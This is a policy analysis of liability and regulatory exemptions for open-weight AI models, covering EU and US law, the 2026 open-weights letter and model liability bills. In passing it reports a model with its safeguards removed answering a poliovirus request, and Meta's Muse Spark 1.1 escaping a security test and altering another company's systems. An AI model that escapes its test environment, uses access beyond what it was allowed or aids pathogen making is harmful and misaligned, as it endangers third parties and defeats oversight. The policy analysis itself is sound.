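In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) disputes the claim that open models break up oligopolies. Until January 2025, Atkinson was a lawyer at Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights.

Large companies have often used open-source software against each other. IBM put a billion dollars into Linux to challenge Microsoft, and Google used Android to compete with Apple. Android and iOS now run about 99.5% of mobile devices. Atkinson also points to Microsoft's market value, which rose from $1.7 trillion in late 2022 to $3.66 trillion in November 2025. Only a few companies have the computing power, private data, staff and access to customers needed to build leading models. Atkinson adds that most small businesses find it easier and cheaper to buy access through an API than to run a model themselves.

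Rising share prices don't show how concentrated the market would have been without open models. Atkinson acknowledges that AI start-ups grew faster in percentage terms. The point about convenience is also weaker now, because businesses can use open-weight models through an API from a host such as Fireworks, as Cursor did.

Atkinson's argument about who trains the models is stronger. Alibaba and Nvidia are already large companies, and Nobel and colleagues agree that open weights achieve little if a handful of firms control computing. Open weights therefore do more for competition among companies that build on models than among those that train the leading ones.

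The best argument against exempting only small developers is that small developers who modify models depend on weights from large companies, just as implant makers depended on DuPont. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, an exemption for the people who fine-tune it would be worth much less.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Atkinson notes that people can easily remove a downloaded model's safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. When Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, the model answered.

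Supporters of an exemption argue that a law requiring developers to include safeguards is pointless if someone can strip them out in minutes. MacCarthy replies that closed models have similar weaknesses and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave safeguards out of them.

Both sides are partly right, because they have different users in mind. A clinic that runs a model unchanged benefits from its safeguards, as do its patients. A determined criminal will remove those safeguards, so the only precautions that help against him are ones that survive fine-tuning, such as filtering the training data. Developers take these precautions before release, so an exemption covering that stage would give up the public's best protection against such misuse.

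### A narrow harbour for research

Atkinson would protect some non-commercial research. A developer would have to meet four conditions:

- it is a non-profit organisation
- its main purpose is scientific research
- it releases its work only for non-commercial use, under a licence that makes people share adaptations on the same terms
- it gives access only to verified researchers

Anyone else could ask a democratic body for an exemption and explain why they need it. Atkinson mostly discusses copyright, privacy and contract claims over training data, but a legislature could apply the same conditions to exemptions from liability for harmful outputs.

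The last condition would exclude every open-weight model, since by definition anyone may download one. A university that wanted protection would have to put its model behind a login and check each applicant. Checking 10,000 applicants at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Start-ups couldn't build products on the restricted model, so the safe harbour would protect research without helping competition.

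Choi suggests a looser version for academic code. Universities could publish the code on a separate site marked for research only, and limit access to credentialed researchers where safety matters more. For AI, this would let most academic models stay public while warning clinics not to use them with patients.

### The 2026 dispute over bans

In July 2026 some Trump administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy describes these as retaliation for alleged distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government was also considering a ban on Chinese models, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

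The Nvidia letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first tweet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter, which suggests it did much of the organising.

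OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signers. James reports that none of the signers sold access to a closed frontier model, but Meta may be an exception because it had offered its closed Muse Spark 1.1 through an API since 9 July. The signers had commercial interests too. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Shepard also notes that the letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot.

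OpenAI signed the letter later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Microsoft's online copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signers by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Microsoft has since closed the list. Anthropic isn't on it, but had also come out against blanket bans by 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

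The letter's signers oppose "premature restrictions on open models" and ask for protections tied to demonstrated harms. They don't ask for immunity from damages. A company can oppose a ban on open weights and still accept that a careless developer should pay for injuries.

A ban might also violate the First Amendment. Nobel and colleagues note that courts could treat publishing weights as protected speech, by analogy with *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a 1990s case about encryption code. Scholars disagree about whether courts should do so, and the appeals court withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein* when it agreed to rehear the case.

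MacCarthy agrees with the signers that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but thinks their campaign went too far. The administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which MacCarthy attributes partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. During a security test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse Meta from the same tests.

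MacCarthy argues that a review has force only if the government can ban models that fail it. The technology writer Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. This answer is convincing for the largest models, which need data-centre equipment, but much less so for a small model that fits on a laptop and that thousands of people have already copied.

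### Three exemptions from regulatory duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data itself.

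A developer can lose this exemption in three ways:

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model isn't exempt if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts companies with many users. Meta's Llama models therefore don't qualify, because their licences set a limit of 700 million monthly users.

A developer can't charge for the model or make people buy support to use it, but the guidelines allow the developer to offer optional paid services.

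The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a model that uses all its weights for every token takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Such a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. One with 200 billion weights, trained on the same number of tokens, would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ and lose the exemption. Its developer would also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

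Qiu, Laufer and colleagues point out in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) that the definition of an open-source model remains ambiguous despite these tests. Most fine-tuners need no exemption, because the guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, largely exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also creates a category of "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support free software for businesses. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some security problems, but regulators can't fine it for breaking these rules. A company that sells the software must meet the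 full requirements. Nobody has settled whether a file of weights alone counts as software under the Act.

California's exemption from its age law for operating systems depends only on the software's licence. The 2025 law requires providers to ask for a user's age at account set-up and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that many versions of Linux, a free operating system, have no central accounts and rely on volunteers. In 2026 legislators revised the law to exempt anyone whose licence lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" the software. They also made clear that the law doesn't cover mere components. Colorado took a similar approach.

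Slater thinks a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls, and doesn't conclude that open projects should be exempt from regulation in general. California's revision fits this principle reasonably well, since a volunteer project without accounts has no way to ask for anyone's age.

All three laws concern regulatory duties. None of their exemptions stops an injured person from suing. The EU's Product Liability Directive is different, because its exclusion for non-commercial open-source software removes liability for damages. A company that publishes Apache-licensed weights and sells optional cloud services could therefore be exempt from some paperwork under the AI Act and still be strictly liable for injuries. (Apache is a common licence that permits almost any use.)

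Exempting a model from a safety duty can still affect a lawsuit. European courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. American courts often treat a similar breach as evidence of negligence. A person hurt by an exempt model can't use either argument and has to prove the defect or negligence in another way.

### Four developers and three tests

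A legislature that wants to exempt "open" developers from a liability rule could base the exemption on the licence, on whether the release is commercial, or on the developer's size. Its choice could affect whether the exemption covers a large company whose licence excludes its biggest competitors, a start-up that charges businesses to use its downloadable model, a university that publishes everything, or a hobbyist who fine-tunes the large company's model for fun.

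| | Openness of licence | Commercial activity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's restricted-licence model | Fails | Fails if the release brings in cloud customers | Fails |
| Start-up's paid open-weight model | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| University's fully open model | Passes | Usually passes | Passes if the law counts only the project's staff and budget |
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | Fails, because the company's terms still apply | Passes | Passes |

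A test based only on the licence protects the university at first. But the large company can pass at any time by dropping its restrictions, and it may lose little by doing so. The start-up can't drop its restrictions because its income comes from licence fees, and the hobbyist has no right to change the company's terms. The test could therefore protect the richest of the four and exclude two of the smallest.

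Exempting only non-commercial activity protects universities and hobbyists but not start-ups, which are the most likely of the three types of small developer to grow into competitors.

A size test would help the start-up and the hobbyist, but a small team can publish a dangerous model. The test could also exclude a university that employs 20,000 people, even if only six of them work on the model. If a developer had to pass all three tests, only the university could qualify, and only if the law ignored its other staff.

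No single test can decide who should be exempt, because supporters give different reasons for an exemption. Nobody who publishes weights can control the copies other people run, so a legislature should exempt every publisher from monitoring and recalling those copies. Fixed compliance costs are harder for small publishers to bear, so it should give start-ups, university projects and hobbyists simpler paperwork. Neither reason justifies excusing any publisher from taking reasonable care before release.

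### Publishing weights to escape liability

A broad exemption would also give incumbents a new reason to publish their weights. Suppose a company runs a closed model and expects to pay $60 million a year in damages. Publishing the weights would cost it $40 million a year in profit, because some customers would move to other hosts. If publishing also made the company immune from every claim about the model, it would gain $20 million a year, although the model would be no safer. People injured by the company's own chatbot would lose their claims, even though the company could still log the chatbot's answers and correct its mistakes.

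Legislators can avoid this by exempting only copies that the developer doesn't run. The company would then remain liable for its own chatbot, and would save only the part of the $60 million in damages that came from customers who moved to other hosts. If that part were a quarter, the company would save $15 million and lose $40 million, so the exemption alone would not make publishing worthwhile.

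A company could also use someone else's exemption. Atkinson gives the example of Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages and lets anyone use them. Many websites block AI companies' data-collecting programs but not Common Crawl's, so the companies can still get the pages from Common Crawl. In the same way, a large company could pay an exempt research group to train and publish a model, then build a medical chatbot on it. If the chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose, the company could blame the original weights, whose developer would be immune. The exemption should therefore leave the company fully liable as the seller of the chatbot, and shouldn't cover a research group that a company commissions to train a model.

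## Assessing two liability bills step by step

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for American state legislators. Neither contains a safe harbour or an exemption for open-weight models. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat powerful AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. In December three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which combines liability with government testing.

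Seven questions help show whom each bill would burden: which developers it covers, which harms it covers, what an open-weight developer must do to comply, whether the developer can do it, what compliance costs relative to the developer's size, who pays if the developer can't comply, and which past industry faced something similar.

### Who the product liability bill covers

The product liability bill covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covers anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier AI model, which the bill defines without a minimum size. A model qualifies if it can handle two kinds of mental work, such as language and reasoning, and is capable of causing death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure when it runs without meaningful human control.

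Almost any general-purpose chatbot could meet that definition, because a chatbot that tells a patient to take methotrexate every day can kill her. The bill could cover the developer of a model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, even though that training takes less than 1% of 10²⁶ operations. It could also cover the twelve-person start-up that fine-tunes a model into a medical chatbot, and a hobbyist who does the same for fun. The bill excludes a model built and used only for one well-defined task in a constrained setting, but a chatbot that answers any medical question probably doesn't qualify.

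The bill's findings refer to "a small number of developers", so the institute may not have meant it to reach so far, but a court would start with the definitions. The bill's only revenue figure, $25 million a year from customers in the state, doesn't exempt developers who earn less. Earning that much is one of several ways a developer can be connected to the state, and an injury to a resident is enough by itself.

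The bill doesn't define harm, so the state's existing product liability law would mostly determine which harms people can claim for. That law usually covers physical injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. The arthritis patient could therefore bring a claim under the bill, while the client who missed a filing deadline because of Harvey Tenet probably couldn't.

For the patient, the bill removes the argument that software is a service rather than a product. It also names the developer as the manufacturer, whether or not the developer sold anything. This would weaken the defence that Ramakrishnan expects to protect many free releases under current law.

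### Substantial alteration of released weights

A developer stops being the manufacturer if someone else has substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. The alteration has to change the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. The developer has to prove both the alteration and the causal link.

Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as substantial alteration. Neither does any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Publishing weights enables every kind of modification, and every developer knows it, so developers of open-weight models can almost never use the exception. The AI LEAD Act has much the same weakness. A closed developer has a better chance of using the exception, for example if a thief steals its weights and alters them.

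The bill also addresses published weights directly. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each of them is a manufacturer, including the developer of the base model and any that released weights enabling the deployment that caused the harm.

Suppose, as before, that the start-up's version gives the wrong methotrexate schedule far more often than the original model. The start-up's training clearly caused most of the danger, but it was ordinary fine-tuning, so the original developer is still a manufacturer. The developer would have to rely on another clause, which makes each company jointly and severally liable only "to the extent" that its own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The test results would help the developer a great deal under that clause, but it would be making that argument late in the case, after paying for experts and lawyers.

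### What an open-weight developer would have to show

The patient would still have to prove a defect under the state's ordinary tests. The bill adds a long list of evidence for courts to consider, and an open-weight developer can produce only some of it.

| Evidence | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, including attempts to remove safeguards by fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
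| Written warnings about known faults and the model's intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards that resist removal | Largely, because it controls fine-tuning | Only measures such as filtering the training data |
| A person's ability to stop the model in time | Yes | Yes for whoever runs the copy, no for the developer |
| Limits on access and monitoring of use | Yes | Only on its own servers |
| Investigation of incidents, followed by an update or withdrawal | Yes | It can publish a corrected version but can't replace old copies |
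| Logs of the model's behaviour, kept for at least six years | Yes | Only from its own servers |

The last row, on record-keeping, is a separate duty. The other rows are factors for a court to weigh, and several depend on what is appropriate for the model's risks. Under the clause on stopping the model, the question is whether a human being could have prevented the harm, and that person need not work for the developer. A clinic that runs a downloaded model can switch it off at any time, so an open-weight model could do well on this factor. Courts may also consider precautions taken by other companies in the supply chain, such as a host's monitoring of use.

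The rule on records is harder to meet. If a developer can't produce the required records, including "telemetry and logs of model behavior", a court may assume the records would have hurt its case. An open-weight developer never had logs from other people's computers. The wording allows a judge to punish it for that, though a sensible one wouldn't. Slater criticises policy proposals for assuming that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, and this clause has the same flaw.

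The developer would also lose some protections. Following a regulation or an industry standard, or matching the state of the art, wouldn't by itself defeat a claim. Terms of service couldn't waive or limit claims under the bill. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

### Indemnities, costs and who would pay

Companies often promise in contracts to cover another company's losses from lawsuits. The bill voids any such promise that a company in the supply chain makes to a frontier developer. An open-weight developer therefore couldn't use its licence to pass its liability to a start-up, which would benefit start-ups with no power to negotiate.

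However, the broad definition of a frontier developer means this clause can also work against them. If the definition includes the medical start-up, a large cloud company's promise to cover the start-up's losses is void too. Without that promise, the start-up will find it harder to reassure a hospital that might have to share the cost, and the hospital has one more reason to buy from an incumbent.

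The fixed cost also takes up the largest share of small developers' budgets. Suppose a ten-person team with a budget of $2 million publishes four versions of its model a year and spends $50,000 testing each. Testing costs the team $200,000 a year, or 10% of its budget, and after six years it has to keep records on 24 versions. A lab with revenue of $20 billion could run the same tests on 40 versions for 0.01% of its revenue.

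If the start-up can't pay an award, the patient can seek it from the other companies whose conduct helped cause the harm. These may include the clinic, the original developer and a host, because the bill defines distributors to include hosts. If the developer is Chinese, she may be able to collect only from the American companies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that Chinese laboratories are now the global default for open weights, so this would happen often. An American open-weight lab such as Ai2 would not have the practical protection of being hard to collect from.

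The bill most resembles the implant case, because it gives injured people a reason to sue a distant supplier when the company that made the final product has failed. Developers would be in a weaker position than DuPont, the supplier in that case, which had the law on its side. The bill would also cover new injuries from old models, regardless of release date, much as aircraft makers were liable for planes they had sold decades earlier. For small developers, though, the broad definition of a frontier developer is a more immediate problem than either of these.

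### The companion bill on catastrophes

ARCH covers far fewer developers. A company has to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations *and* develop, maintain or control a frontier model, which here means one capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
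- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months and across all of one developer's models. If a chatbot contributed to one death a year for every 10 million users, a developer with a billion users would reach 100 deaths in a year without any single disaster. This way of counting affects the largest developers most.

The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", the legal category that includes blasting with explosives, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proof of a defect a "significant hurdle" in product liability cases. State attorneys general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit for attacks on critical infrastructure.

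Under a special clause for open weights, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any deployment of the weights, or by any model derived from them, within five years of release. The general rule has no five-year limit and no foreseeability condition. If the special clause replaces the general rule, an open-weight developer gets better terms than a closed one, but if it only adds to the general rule, the five-year limit has no effect. Courts often prefer the more specific clause, but one more sentence in the bill could settle which reading applies.

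Taking care is no defence against this liability, so an open-weight developer can only reduce the risk before release, buy insurance or keep the weights private. Suppose a large company's release has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. Over five years the expected damages come to $50 million, so the company will publish only if the release earns it more than that. A covered lab with assets of only $200 million would expect to lose at most $1 million and might publish the same model. The rule therefore deters the companies best able to compensate victims far more than those that would go bankrupt.

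Strict liability for harm on this scale is defensible, because nobody should publish a model whose expected harm exceeds its value to users. But, as under the CLAIM Act, an open-weight developer that earns only part of that value may also hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

Deployers, hosts, modifiers below the threshold and accredited universities aren't liable under ARCH unless they share management with a covered developer. This largely spares small companies, though victims can still sue them under other laws. Small companies could also suffer indirectly, as implant makers did, if large developers stopped publishing the weights they build on. These exemptions also leave the victims of an unreachable Chinese developer with nobody else to pursue under the bill.

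ARCH voids any contract under which someone other than a frontier developer must "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer. Liability insurance is such a contract, so the bill, read literally, would void the developer's insurance. The institute was evidently concerned with contracts that push liability onto business customers, and a court might limit the clause to those, but the bill should explicitly exempt insurers.

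The chain of liable developers also includes the maker of any base model that was distilled into the harmful one. The bill doesn't distinguish authorized from unauthorized distillation, so if a Chinese lab trained an open-weight model on the outputs of an American closed model without permission, the American company could be jointly liable for a catastrophe the Chinese model caused. The company could argue that its contribution was too remote, and that argument should usually succeed.

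Nuclear power is a closer comparison for ARCH than vaccines, aircraft or implants, although the roles are reversed. Most countries with nuclear plants put liability on the company that runs the plant and protect its suppliers. They also require insurance, and many cap total liability. ARCH puts liability on the company that supplied the model and protects whoever runs it. It does not require insurance or cap liability.

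### What the SAFE AI Act summaries describe

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Beyer said then that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

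According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties".

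That phrase is their entire description of the liability rule. Neither their account of the draft nor the sponsors' November statement gives a coverage threshold or explains how the bill would treat open weights or later fine-tuning. This assessment of SAFE therefore rests on summaries rather than the draft's wording, and anyone relying on it should check those three points in the draft.

The bill's sponsors are targeting "frontier labs", so it may not cover a small team that trains a modest model. It might still cover a start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model, unless the definition of a developer excludes it.

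The liability rule seems to target AI agents. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If an agent told to find cheap flights breaks into an airline's computers, the airline is clearly a third party. The arthritis patient probably isn't, because she was using the chatbot herself and it only gave her bad advice.

A rule's reach also depends on whose intention counts. If a criminal tells a modified model to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but the developer doesn't. A rule that covered only actions the user didn't intend would exclude such misuse and spare open-weight developers one of their largest risks. If the rule instead covered any action the developer didn't intend, it would include nearly every crime committed with a downloaded copy.

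**Can an open-weight developer comply?** A developer can meet requirements to write a safety framework, let evaluators test its model before it publishes the weights, and report incidents that happen on its own servers or that it hears about. It can't detect incidents on other people's computers or obey an order to halt copies that others have downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. For a halt order, those would be download sites and companies that run large models, but people could still run small models on their own laptops.

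**Cost relative to size.** If the government pays for the testing, a small developer avoids the price of a private audit, an advantage over the certification schemes. But waiting for the review could cost more than the audit. A ten-person team that spends $2 million a year would spend $500,000 during a three-month review, though it could do other work meanwhile. A large lab would spend far more in total but has other products to sell while it waits.

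Another provision could favour incumbents. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If the limit were measured against each company's previous model, it would slow a leader improving in small steps less than a newcomer catching up in large ones. Moonshot's score on its own hacking test, for example, more than doubled between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. A limit on absolute capability would instead slow the leader more.

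The summaries list no substitute, such as a deployer or compensation fund, to pay if the developer can't. An airline attacked by an agent built on Moonshot's weights would probably have to use existing law to sue the company that ran the agent.

Among past industries, childhood vaccines are the closest parallel to SAFE, because a regulator would check the product before release and injured people could still sue. Philipson and colleagues argue that liability adds little safety when a regulator does this. Their argument is weaker for AI models because nobody yet knows how well government evaluators can predict what a modified model will do, so some liability for carelessness is still useful. Unlike the vaccine programme, SAFE appears from the summaries to have no compensation fund.

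### Would SAFE end open-weight releases?

The summaries of SAFE contain no ban on publishing weights, but they describe three powers or rules that could amount to one, depending on how Congress and regulators write them. A claim that SAFE would end open-weight releases would need to cite wording in the draft with that effect.

A safety standard that required developers to monitor or recall every copy of a model would in effect ban open-weight releases above the coverage threshold, while a standard that covered only testing before release would still allow them.

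The Commerce Secretary could also refuse permission more readily for open weights, since a mistaken approval cannot be reversed. That would be justified for a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but much harder to justify for a model whose abilities are already available in older downloadable models.

Finally, the liability rule could make a developer pay for any harm caused by an agent that runs on its weights, no matter how careful the developer was or who built the agent. The CLAIM Act raises the same concern. Under such a rule, large developers would have a strong reason to keep their best models private.

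The claim therefore overstates what the summaries describe, but it could be right about the largest models. Developers below the threshold would be affected mainly because they use weights from larger developers.

Small developers would have some time to prepare. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. They consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Some open-weight developers might also react early, since app developers began to hold back new apps well before the GDPR took effect.

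Two other federal bills compete with SAFE. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification bodies for testing. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could adopt either of the institute's model bills on top of a federal law, and passing every federal test wouldn't protect a developer from a jury trial there.

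### Four actors compared

| Actor | Product liability bill | ARCH | SAFE draft, judged from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed incumbent | Covered, but it can supply most of the evidence and absorb the cost | Heavy exposure for catastrophes, including gradual ones | Covered, with possible delays to releases and limits on growth |
| Open-weight lab | A manufacturer even after most fine-tuning, with few logs to defend itself | If above 10²⁶ operations, strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for at least five years | Can pass tests before release, but can't halt or monitor copies |
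| Modifier | Probably a frontier developer itself, and may lose large suppliers' promises to cover its losses | Not liable if it is below the threshold and independent | Depends on the definition of a developer |
| Small deployer | May share an award if its conduct helped cause the harm | Not liable if independent | Probably not the main target, but may remain liable under existing law |

### One amendment to each bill

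Legislators could help small developers most by adding the 10²⁶ threshold to the product liability bill's definitions of both a frontier model and a frontier developer. Changing only the definition of a developer wouldn't be enough, because a small team that published its own model could still be liable as a deployer. With both changes, the bill wouldn't cover a university or start-up that trains a modest model. A small company that fine-tunes a much larger model could still share liability as a deployer, but it wouldn't be a manufacturer or have to keep six years of logs. A large supplier could also promise again to cover the small company's losses.

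The amendment would make it harder for people injured by smaller models to win compensation, because they would have to persuade a court that the model is a product or prove carelessness. If the arthritis patient's chance of winning against a start-up that has $1 million fell from 60% to 40%, she would recover $200,000 less from it on average. Victims could still sue a small team for negligence if it recklessly published a dangerous model.

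The most useful change to ARCH, which already spares most small developers directly, would be to let covered developers escape liability for released weights if they took every reasonable precaution before release. Large developers would then have less reason to stop publishing the weights that small companies use. But victims could be left with enormous losses, because they would recover nothing from the developer after a $10 billion catastrophe that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A compensation fund would have to be very large to cover those losses.

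SAFE's sponsors should limit liability for copies that the developer doesn't run, unless the draft already does so. The developer would pay only if the version it released behaves in the same harmful way and a reasonable test before release would have revealed it. This would protect small open-weight labs that the bill covers and keep large developers' weights available to people who modify them. But suppose a modified agent does $10 million of damage to an airline, and the company running the agent has only $1 million. If the developer had been careful, the airline would bear the other $9 million, which it might have recovered from a solvent developer under strict liability. Requiring companies that run powerful agents to carry insurance would reduce the airline's loss, but the smallest companies would spend the largest share of their revenue on it.
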